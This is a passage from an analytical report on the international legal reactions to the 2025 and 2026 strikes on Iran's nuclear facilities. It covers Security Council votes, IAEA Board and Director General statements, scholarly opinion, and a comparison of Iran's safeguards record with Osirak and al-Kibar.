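Britain told the Council that the United States had acted "to alleviate that threat" and that British forces had taken no part. It did not call the strikes lawful or unlawful, though in 1981 it had called Israel's raid on Osirak a grave breach of international law. By contrast, President Emmanuel Macron of France acknowledged that the American strikes had no legal framework, but he saw "a legitimacy in neutralising Iran's nuclear structures", according to *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025), an article for the International Bar Association. His acknowledgement is evidence against the legality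 of the strikes, even though he supported their aim.

### Reactions in 2026

When the Security Council met on 28 February 2026, a few hours into the second war, Iran had already fired on American bases in the Gulf. Several governments concentrated on Iran's attacks rather than on the strikes against it. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* records that Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf Cooperation Council, held Iran "fully responsible" for the attacks on Gulf countries and rejected any attempt to justify them. The Arab League's observer, Maged Abdelaziz, criticised Israel for refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but also called Iran's attacks on Arab states unprovoked.

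Russia called the American and Israeli attack aggression, Pakistan condemned it as unwarranted, and China was shocked that it came during negotiations. Colombia's ambassador said that "no State may unilaterally claim the right to attack another" to change its regime. As her objection shows, the 2026 reactions reveal less than those of 2025 about how states judged attacks on nuclear sites, because Israel and the United States were now also attacking Iran's leaders and missile forces. A government could condemn or support the whole war without taking a view on the bombing of Natanz.

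America's allies were divided. Within hours, Canada and Australia issued nearly identical statements of support, both quoted in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Each backed the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", without mentioning self-defence. Britain, France and Germany neither condemned nor defended the attack in their joint statement, which said they had not participated.

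Under the law of state responsibility, a government that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for its help, as Völkerrechtsblog explains. An ally that doubts the legality of a strike therefore has a reason to withhold bases, intelligence or refuelling, and to say publicly that it took no part. It may also just want to avoid Iranian retaliation, so saying that it took no part is weak evidence of its view of the law.

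Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, the Israeli scholars who had defended the June 2025 strikes as part of an existing war, surveyed the reactions in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026). They add Ukraine, Albania and the head of NATO to the supporters. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand gave no legal judgement but supported the war's political aims. Spain was the first European Union member to speak strongly against the attack, and Trump threatened it with sanctions for its legal stance. Italy later joined Spain in rejecting the attack's legality. France also criticised its legality but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

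France had therefore moved some way from Macron's talk of legitimacy the year before. The Gulf monarchies moved in the other direction. They condemned Israel in June 2025 but held Iran responsible in February 2026, though only after Iranian missiles had landed on their territory. Their change is weak evidence of whether they now thought the first strike lawful.

| Reaction | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 |
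|---|---|---|
| Condemned or called unlawful | Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone (doubts); three large groups of states | China, Colombia, Italy, Pakistan, Russia, Spain; African Union |
| Regretted the fighting or avoided a legal verdict | Britain, Denmark, Greece, Guyana, Panama, Somalia, South Korea | Britain, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Panama |
| Endorsed | Israel and the United States, in the Council | Albania, Australia, Canada, Ukraine |
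| No statement of their own to the Council | Most UN members, though many belonged to groups that condemned Israel | Most UN members |

Belgium does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because its foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said that the way the United States and Israel had conducted the operation "does not comply with the norms" but that the operation was "justified for global security". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the war under international law would have little effect and that this was not the time to lecture allies. Neither claimed that the law allowed the attack. Prévot's statement shows that a government can support an attack that it believes broke the rules, so such support does not help to establish a new right of self-defence.

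The condemnations also deserve less than full weight. Shany and Cohen point out that some states that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia itself was in its fifth year of that war. If a government applies the ban on force only to its rivals, its condemnations are weak evidence of what it believes the law to be. But even a hypocritical accusation relies on the existing ban and does not support a new exception.

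### The Council's meetings and votes

The Security Council met at least four times during the 12 days of fighting in June 2025 but did not condemn anyone. Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks under Chapter VII of the Charter and take enforcement measures, much as Iraq had in 1981. Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a milder resolution that demanded an immediate ceasefire, the protection of civilians and a return to diplomacy, according to Dawn's *Pakistan-backed Security Council resolution seeks immediate de-escalation* (2025). Their draft also condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites but did not name Israel or the United States, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

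The three sponsors circulated the draft on 22 June and are not known to have put it to a vote. The United States was likely to oppose it, and the ceasefire two days later made the draft's main demand unnecessary. On 24 June the Council discussed the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme (United Nations, *Diplomacy, Dialogue, Verification Remain Best Option*).

On 11 March 2026, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran for its attacks on Gulf nations. It was the twelfth day of the war. In 1981, the Council had condemned Israel 12 days after the Osirak raid. Bahrain proposed the 2026 resolution on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council and Jordan, and 135 states sponsored it, the most ever for a draft resolution in the Council, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks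 on Gulf nations*.

In the resolution, the Council condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. It found that the attacks breached international law and seriously threatened peace, and demanded that they stop. It also condemned Iranian threats to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "manifest injustice".

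China and Russia abstained rather than veto the resolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that China shared the Gulf countries' concerns but that the text did not reflect the "root cause" of the conflict (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*).

Resolution 2817 does not endorse the attack on Iran. Pakistan and Colombia had both criticised that attack before they voted for the resolution. Their positions were consistent, because a state that has suffered an unlawful attack may defend itself against the attacker but may not bomb neighbours that have not attacked it. Iran said it was aiming only at American bases in the Gulf, which it considered legitimate targets. The Council implicitly rejected that defence when it found the attacks on Iran's neighbours unlawful. The resolution did not list Israel among the victims, so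 the Council made no finding on Iran's missile attacks there, or on whether Iran had a right of self-defence against Israel and the United States.

The Council voted the same day on a Russian draft that urged "all parties" to stop fighting and condemned attacks on civilians. The draft did not identify who had started the war. According to The Week, Russia, China, Pakistan and Somalia voted for it, and the United States and Latvia voted against. The other nine members, including Britain, France, Bahrain and Colombia, abstained.

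| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Condemn attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and demand a ceasefire | – | – | – | No known vote |
| 11 March 2026 | Condemn Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan | 13 | 0 | 2 | Adopted |
| 11 March 2026 | Urge all parties to stop fighting | 4 | 2 | 9 | Failed; needed 9 |
| 7 April 2026 | Protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |

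The war continued to divide the Council along similar lines. It met again after Iran and the United States exchanged strikes in late June 2026. Russia's representative called American and Israeli aggression the root cause, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026). Western members spoke mainly about shipping and Iran's attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait. The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reported that in early November, with peace talks still deadlocked, China and Russia were warning against renewed military action.

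### What the veto hides

The fact that the Council did not condemn the strikes does not show that most members thought them lawful. The United States could block any resolution against itself or Israel, so critics had little reason to negotiate a strong text or force a vote. A result can differ greatly from what the majority wants. Eleven members supported the April draft on shipping, but it failed because China and Russia opposed it, as UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reported.

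The veto may not have been the only obstacle to condemning Israel and the United States. Six states questioned the American strikes on 22 June 2025, but one of them, Iraq, was not on the Council. The other five would have needed four more votes to reach the required nine, all from governments that had avoided judging whether the strikes were legal. Slovenia and Somalia might have agreed, but Britain and France gave no sign that they would.

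The Russian draft of March 2026 fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto. The draft did not mention the attack, so the vote did not measure opinion on it. Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said she agreed with the values in the text but voted against it because Russia was violating them daily in Ukraine. Some of the nine governments that abstained may have felt the same.

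Israel and the United States never asked the Council to authorise their attack. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen by a group of American lawyers, argues that the two states would not have won nine votes even without a veto. That seems right, since even friendly governments such as Britain and Germany would not call the war lawful. The Council's silence on the strikes is therefore consistent with a majority unwilling to condemn them and also with a majority unwilling to approve them.

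A General Assembly vote would be a better measure of states' opinion, because no state has a veto there. The Assembly voted on the Osirak raid in November 1981, but Russia, China and Pakistan did not submit their June 2025 draft resolution to it.

The veto also complicates the comparison with Osirak. The 1981 vote was unanimous only because the United States was willing to condemn Israel, but in 2025 the United States was itself bombing Iran. That change explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. It does not explain why Britain's position changed, because Britain could have repeated its 1981 view in a speech regardless of the US veto. Part of the reason may be that Iran's record with the inspectors was much worse than Iraq's had been.

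### What legal scholars concluded

Most international lawyers who published a view thought the June 2025 strikes unlawful. On 20 June, two days before the American bombing, a group of UN human rights experts called Israel's attack a "blatant act of aggression" and a violation of *jus cogens*, the small set of rules from which states may never depart. The UN Human Rights Council appoints such experts, but they are independent and do not speak for the UN or its members. According to Mekay, the group also found no evidence that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack on Israel or the United States.

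The petition on Völkerrechtsblog reached the same conclusion. It argued mainly that Article 51 requires an actual armed attack, and added that Israel's strikes would fail even the *Caroline* test because no Iranian attack was demonstrably imminent. It cited Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, who said on 17 June that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

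The petition had only 15 signatories when it appeared, so it is weak evidence of what scholars in general thought. The signatories included Olivier Corten, a Belgian authority on the law on the use of force, but also Ali Asghar Soltanieh, who had represented Iran at the IAEA for many years. They also argued against a claim of "preventive self-defense", which Israel's government later said it had not made. Their point about imminence is a better response to the argument Israel did make.

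Other lawyers thought the answer depended on evidence that Israel had not published. Federica D'Alessandra, who co-chairs the International Bar Association's Rule of Law Forum, told Mekay that the law permits anticipatory self-defence under strict conditions, and that the state using force must show the threat was imminent. Mary Ellen O'Connell, of the University of Notre Dame, said no such right exists without Security Council authorisation. She also rejected the claim that Israel and Iran were already at war, because no organised fighting was under way when Israel struck on 13 June.

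Galbraith calls the legality of the American strikes "sharply contested". But she calls the legality of Israel's strikes, on which the American case depended, "tenuous", so her view is closer to the critics' than "contested" suggests.

A minority of scholars defended the strikes. According to CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, the American scholars Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argued on 18 June 2025 that Israel's attack was lawful. Shany and Cohen also defended it, although they did not think an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. Michael Schmitt, the American military lawyer, was open to treating the operation as anticipatory self-defence.

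Much of this support disappeared in 2026. Shortly before the second war, Schmitt and two colleagues wrote that a similar justification no longer existed. Shany and Cohen found the 2026 attack harder to defend than the 2025 strikes, because those strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme and ceasefires had since ended or sharply reduced the fighting. They described a broad consensus among international lawyers that the new operation went beyond self-defence. Their change of view is particularly good evidence of the lost support, since they had accepted Israel's main legal theory the year before.

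Practice Source's *Law school professors say strikes on Iran violate international law* reported that Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former State Department Legal Adviser, called the attack "a war of choice". In April 2026, Just Security published a letter in which more than 100 international law experts said the February strikes had "clearly violated" the UN Charter. Scholars cannot create customary international law, and experts who sign open letters are not a random sample of their profession. But they had to give legal reasons, which most governments avoided.

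Shany and Cohen asked why governments had criticised the war so much less harshly than lawyers had. They suggested that many Western leaders saw it as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase associated with NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, threatened its neighbours and spent decades calling for Israel's destruction, and the Security Council had failed to stop it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* suggests instead that allies either feared Trump or liked the prospect of a weaker Iran. It also questions whether even the governments supporting the war would accept a general rule that others could use against them.

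## What the IAEA said and did after the strikes on Iran

In June 1981, the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Israel within five days of the Osirak raid. After Israel and the United States bombed IAEA-inspected nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, the Board met several times, but there is no record that it condemned either country. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that such attacks should not happen and called for restraint. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and in November 2026 it said they could not return until the IAEA condemned the strikes.

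### What the Agency may do

The IAEA's Statute, a treaty in force since 1957, mainly charges the Agency with helping states use nuclear energy safely for peaceful purposes and with running safeguards. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the Board can cut off the Agency's help as well as report the breach to the Security Council. No article empowers the Agency to decide whether a use of force was lawful. The Statute requires the Agency to notify the Security Council of questions that fall to the Council, as the body mainly responsible for peace and security.

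The Statute also commits the Agency to the principles of the UN Charter, and member states can still give an opinion of an attack, as those on the Board did in 1981. The Director General is under the Board's control and does not speak for any state, so his opinion carries much less legal weight than that of member states.

### Grossi's choice of words

Grossi came closest to a legal judgement on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war. In *Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, he said that Israel had launched a military operation that included attacks on nuclear facilities. He also recalled the General Conference's Resolution 444, which calls any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law.

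He did not say that Israel had committed such a violation. That would have meant treating Natanz as a peaceful facility, and he had repeatedly said he could not verify whether Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful (The National, 2025).

Three days later, in his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi asked all parties for "maximum restraint" and promised to act "within our statutory mandate" to help prevent a nuclear accident, but he did not use the word "violation". On 22 June, after the American bombing, he told the Security Council that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place" and could spread radioactivity across borders (*IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, 2025). He repeated this to the Board the next day in another *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

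Resolution 444 states what the law is, whereas Grossi's statement that attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place" could equally be advice about safety. He supported it by pointing to the danger of a radioactive release. Iran told the Agency that the strikes had caused no such release outside the sites.

Grossi kept to the softer wording in the second war. On 2 March 2026, he repeated the sentence and called the use of force "always the least preferred option", which describes it as a poor choice rather than a breach of the law (IAEA, 2026). In June 2026, he said in strong but non-legal terms that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA, 2026). He did not call the strikes illegal, describe them as aggression or discuss self-defence in any of the statements after 13 June 2025.

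Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of giving Israel a pretext, because his report on Iran's programme had led to the Board's non-compliance finding the day before the attack. Grossi rejected this, telling The National that a report of his "could never be conceived as a justification" for military action.

### The Board's special sessions

The Board held special sessions on the strikes on 16 and 23 June 2025 and again on 2 March 2026, two days into the second war. Russia requested the March session, according to TASS's *No radiation threat, Bushehr plant stable*. Pan-African News Wire (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board it had an inherent responsibility to condemn such attacks and that its credibility would suffer if it did not. Grossi had just told members that he had no sign of damage to any nuclear site, but Najafi said that Natanz had been a target,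 and the Agency soon confirmed damage there.

None of these sessions is known to have produced a condemnation like the one in 1981, or a recommendation to penalise the attackers. No member of the Board has a veto, so a majority of the 35 members could have condemned the strikes. A veto therefore cannot explain the difference, as it partly can in the Security Council. But there is no record of a vote on a condemnation, so the outcome does not show how many members would have supported one.

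In June 2026 the IAEA Board passed a US-backed resolution demanding that Iran account for its enriched uranium, which Tehran called "whitewashing military aggression", according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). In September the Board adopted a resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. China opposed it, arguing that the American and Israeli strikes were the root cause of the breakdown in cooperation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026).

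### The draft that Iran withdrew

Iran instead sought a condemnation from the General Conference, where every member state has a vote. In September 2025 it submitted a draft resolution with Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025). Newsday (2025) also lists Cuba and Zimbabwe as sponsors.

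The draft "strongly condemns" the "deliberate and unlawful attacks" on Iran's nuclear sites in June and calls them clear violations of international law. It also states a general rule that facilities under IAEA safeguards "shall not be subject to any kind of attack or threat of attack". This rule would have been easier to apply than the one in Resolution 444, because records show which sites are under safeguards, whereas attackers usually deny that a site is peaceful. The passages that the two outlets quote contain no exception for self-defence.

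On 18 September, hours before a possible vote, Najafi told the Conference that the sponsors were deferring the draft until the following year. He said that many members had privately reported "severe pressure and intimidation" from the United States. Western diplomats partly confirmed this to reporters on condition of anonymity. They said that the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor, had lobbied heavily and had raised the possibility of cutting its funding if the Conference adopted the draft and moved to curtail Israel's rights in the Agency.

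The American representative, Howard Solomon, said the draft "distorted international law", quoted earlier resolutions out of context and "would have been overwhelmingly defeated". Nobody can check that prediction, but the sponsors would have had little reason to withdraw a draft they expected to pass.

Najafi and Solomon could both have been right, since American pressure might have created the majority Solomon was counting on. A government that planned to vote against the draft to protect the Agency's budget was not expressing a view on whether the strikes were legal. But pressure does not always work. In 1981, 51 states voted to condemn the Osirak raid despite American threats over Israel's possible suspension.

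### The General Conference of September 2026

There is no record of the deferred draft coming to a vote when the Conference met again, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Iran did call for a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities, according to *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026), by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. РИА Новости reported that Iran also called for the suspension of American membership. Suspension would have needed a two-thirds majority, which Iraq had failed to win against Israel in 1982.

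Iran's mission in Vienna said that Iran had won a seat on the General Committee, which helps to run the session, despite American efforts to prevent it (Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026)). The post is procedural, so members that supported Iran for it were not judging the strikes.

The Conference ended without agreement on any of the five resolutions it usually adopts to guide the Agency's work on safeguards, safety, security, technical cooperation and peaceful uses. Russia's mission announced this with regret, but RIA Novosti's report gives no cause. The dispute over attacks may have contributed, because states would be likely to raise the bombing of nuclear sites in resolutions on safeguards and safety. But the war in Ukraine divides many of the same states over the same subjects, and no published evidence shows whether either dispute was responsible.

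### How inspectors lost track of the uranium

While diplomats argued over a condemnation, the Agency lost the ability to account for Iran's most sensitive material. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from an inspected site. According to Iran International's *IAEA chief says agency cannot account for 900 pounds of enriched uranium*, Iranian officials later told the Agency that they had moved enriched uranium before the American strikes but did not say where.

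UN News (2025) reported that on 25 June, the day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament approved a bill to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The bill became law a week later, and inspections then required the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

Araghchi and Grossi agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections, including reports on the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany had already begun the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran, and Iran stopped applying the agreement when the sanctions returned later that month. It formally ended the agreement in November, after the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites but not Natanz, Isfahan or Fordow, which Grossi considered more significant, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World.

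The second war stopped all Agency inspections in Iran, including these visits, in February 2026. Inspections resumed with a single routine visit to the Bushehr power station around the beginning of June. Bushehr was still the only site the Agency was inspecting in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

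The missing material includes an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of it. Inspectors normally count material, then use seals, cameras and repeat visits to make sure that nobody has moved it. After a year without access, they could no longer rely on their original count. The uranium may be buried in damaged tunnels, stored elsewhere or partly destroyed. The strikes wrecked the plants that could have enriched it further, but they also led to the loss of the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was using it for weapons.

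### Iran's conditions for letting inspectors back

On 29 November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran would not allow inspections while the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks, according to Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026). Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) reported that the three countries had set different conditions in a joint statement earlier that month. They wanted an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur. They argued that the attacks had made normal inspections impracticable, and cited Bushehr as proof of Iran's good faith.

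Iran's safeguards agreement does not make inspections depend on the Agency's opinion of an attack. Eslami's demand for a condemnation fits poorly with the claim that inspections are impracticable, because a condemnation would not make a bombed tunnel safer to enter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle remained. They warned that letting a state choose when and how to meet its obligations would be a devastating blow to the safeguards system (Anadolu's *İran'dan ABD ve E3 ülkelerine nükleer tesislere saldırılar üzerinden "çifte standart" tepkisi*).

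Iran's argument about secrecy is stronger. It told member states that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. The attackers already know where Natanz and Fordow are, but they may not know where Iran has put its uranium, which Iran would have to declare to the Agency. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's fear is reasonable and justifies negotiating protections for the information, but Iran still has a duty to declare the material.

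### Did Grossi apply a double standard?

Iran's charge of double standards rests largely on the word "condemn". After a drone killed an electrician from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 9 November 2026, the IAEA said that Grossi "strongly condemned" the attack, according to Xinhua's *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant employee killed in Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna called the phrase commendable and asked why he had not used it about the bombing of Iran's sites or the killing of its scientists. According to Voice of Vienna's *Iran Accuses Nuclear Watchdog Chief of Picking Sides on Condemnations* (2026), the mission accused him of silence and of building his résumé. Grossi is a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto his appointment.

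Grossi addressed the Security Council and the Board of Governors about the strikes within hours or days, so the accusation of silence is wrong, though he chose different words.

| Date of attack | Target | Grossi's description | Condemned? | Attacker named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Natanz, Iran | Recalled the resolution calling such attacks a violation | No | Yes, Israel |
| 22 June 2025 | Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran | "should never take place" | No | Yes, the United States |
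| 27 April 2026 | Driver at Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine | "must not take place" | No | No |
| 17 May 2026 | Barakah power station, United Arab Emirates | "a serious compromise of nuclear safety" | Not in his June statement to the Board | No |
| 15 July 2026 | Chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia | "unacceptable attack" | Yes | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Electrician from Zaporizhzhia | "unacceptable attacks" | Yes, strongly | No |

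Grossi did not condemn every attack outside Iran. When a drone killed a driver at Zaporizhzhia in April, the Agency's statement was much like those on Iran, according to Interfax's *Attacks on Zaporozhye NPP unacceptable, IAEA opens probe* (2026). The strike on Barakah cut outside power to a working reactor, which ran on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours (Arms Control Association, *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns*, 2026). Grossi called this a serious compromise of safety but did not use the word "condemn" to the Board.

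Grossi identified Israel and the United States as the attackers in Iran but did not condemn them. At Zaporizhzhia, he condemned the attacks without saying who was responsible, including the latest one (Katola, 2026, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*). He explained in 2024 that the Agency needed "indisputable evidence" before it could blame anyone, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*. That requirement cannot explain his restraint over Iran, because both attackers had announced what they had done. He may have avoided condemning those strikes because it would have meant condemning two member states by name.

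Grossi's mandate may also explain the difference. Killing the staff of a large power station threatens its safe operation, while the bombed enrichment plants posed little danger to people outside them. But in its *Iran Statement at the Special Session of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the Board that one strike had hit a structure 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr and caused casualties. If, as Iran maintains, Grossi did not condemn that strike either, a concern for safety does not explain the difference.

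Grossi rejected the charge on 18 November, saying he could treat Iran and Israel differently because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That difference explains why his inspectors have wider powers in Iran than in Israel, but it is irrelevant to whether to condemn an attack. The argument also cannot apply to the United States, which belongs to the treaty. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, replied that Grossi was confusing a state's formal status with the Agency's duty to be impartial, according to Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026).

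Governments were inconsistent too, and their words count for more as evidence of *opinio juris*. At a special session on Barakah in June 2026, which four Arab states had called, the EU said "We strongly condemn this attack". Britain also condemned it, in Farrey's *UK statement to the extraordinary IAEA Board of Governors meeting, June 2026*. After Israel bombed Natanz, the EU (2025) had expressed only "serious concern" about a spiral of violence. Barakah is a working power station in a country that nobody accuses of seeking a bomb, so a government could consistently condemn that attack and not the one on Natanz. But it would then be judging attacks by the danger and the target's record, rather than by a rule that protects every inspected site.

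## Whether breaches of safeguards predict a milder reaction

IAEA inspectors had reported no violation by Iraq when Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Syria had hidden its reactor and Iran had obstructed inspectors for years. The Council condemned neither the 2007 strike on Syria nor the later strikes on Iran.

These outcomes suggest the hypothesis that governments condemn strikes on states that comply with their safeguards agreements but tolerate them when the state is in breach. If so, a breach gives an attacker some protection from criticism but no right to attack.

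### How the Board finds and reports a breach

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides by simple majority whether the state is in non-compliance. If it finds non-compliance, the Board "shall" call on the state to remedy the breach and report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this sequence as automatic in theory. In practice, the Board has sometimes waited many months before reporting a state.

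If the state still does not comply, the Agency can end assistance, ask for the return of nuclear materials and equipment, and suspend its membership rights, but the Statute provides no penalty involving force.

Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that non-compliance has no accepted definition. He takes it to mean a material breach, one that violates a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state without proof that it is making a bomb, if the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. A finding may therefore mean only that a state has refused to answer questions.

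The vagueness also allows politics to influence findings of breach. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, calls the Board a political body and thinks the lack of a shared definition encouraged many members to vote on other grounds. A state with few allies on the Board is more likely to be found in breach, and probably also has fewer defenders if it is bombed.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

The Board made no finding against Iraq until July 1991, ten years after the Osirak raid and six months after the US-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha.

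The IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011, nearly four years after Israel destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar. Its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), bases the finding on Syria's failure to declare the reactor and supply its design. In the same resolution, the Board decided to report Syria to the Security Council. Only 17 of the 35 members voted in favour, according to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Some abstaining members thought the case too weak because the Agency had called the building only "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs reports that the Agency's experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification.

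Russia used Israel's strike to argue for leniency towards Syria, saying that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat". A diplomat from a country that abstained told Crail much the same. The Board's resolution against Syria also mildly criticised Israel by noting the regret of Yukiya Amano, then Director General, that force had been used "before the Agency was given an opportunity to establish the facts". The Secretary-General sent the finding to the Security Council a week later (UN, 2011). Hibbs expected the Council to take no action because Russia and China had voted against the resolution, and it is not known to have taken any.

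The IAEA Board of Governors first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council the following February, according to the Arms Control Association. The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The IAEA had concluded that three of these sites belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a weapon in 2025.

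The day before Israel attacked, the Board put off reporting Iran to the Council and backed a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran".

The Board held back its report at four more meetings, in September and November 2025 and March and June 2026, to give Iran time to change course, according to a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). It reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, with Russia, China and Niger opposed (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters, 2026). Israel and the United States had started both wars before the Board sent the 2025 finding to the Council.

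UN Geneva (2025) reports the vote on the original finding on Iran, and *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports the November 2025 vote. The source for the June 2026 vote is the resolution itself, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2011 | Find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Council | 17 | 6 | 11 |
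| 12 June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand information about Iran's uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeat that Iran is in non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

By June 2026 the Board was also complaining that Iran had kept inspectors from verifying its declared uranium for a year, a problem that began with the bombing. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman argued that the attacks had caused everything the Board called a violation, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

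His argument makes it harder to use Iran's record to excuse the 2026 attack, because part of that record resulted from the 2025 strikes. An attacker should not be able to improve its case for a second attack by driving out the inspectors with the first. His argument does not affect the 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct before any strike.

### Comparing the strikes

| Strike and attacker | Target's safeguards record at the time | Security Council | IAEA | Did the attacker admit it? | Did a permanent member take part? | Was a war under way? |
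|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, 1980 (Iran) | No finding | No debate | No action | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Osirak, 1981 (Israel) | No finding | Condemned | Condemned | Yes | No | No open fighting |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 (Iraq) | No finding | No condemnation | No condemnation | Mostly denied | No | Yes |
| Tuwaitha, 1991 (US-led coalition) | No finding until July | Had authorised the war | No condemnation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
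| al-Kibar, 2007 (Israel) | Secret reactor; finding in 2011 | No debate | Regret, in 2011 | Not until 2018 | No | No open fighting |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2022 (Russia) | No finding | No condemnation; Russia had a veto | Board deplored it | Admitted holding the plant, denied starting the fire | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, 13 June 2025 (Israel) | Finding the day before | No condemnation | No condemnation | Yes | No | Disputed |
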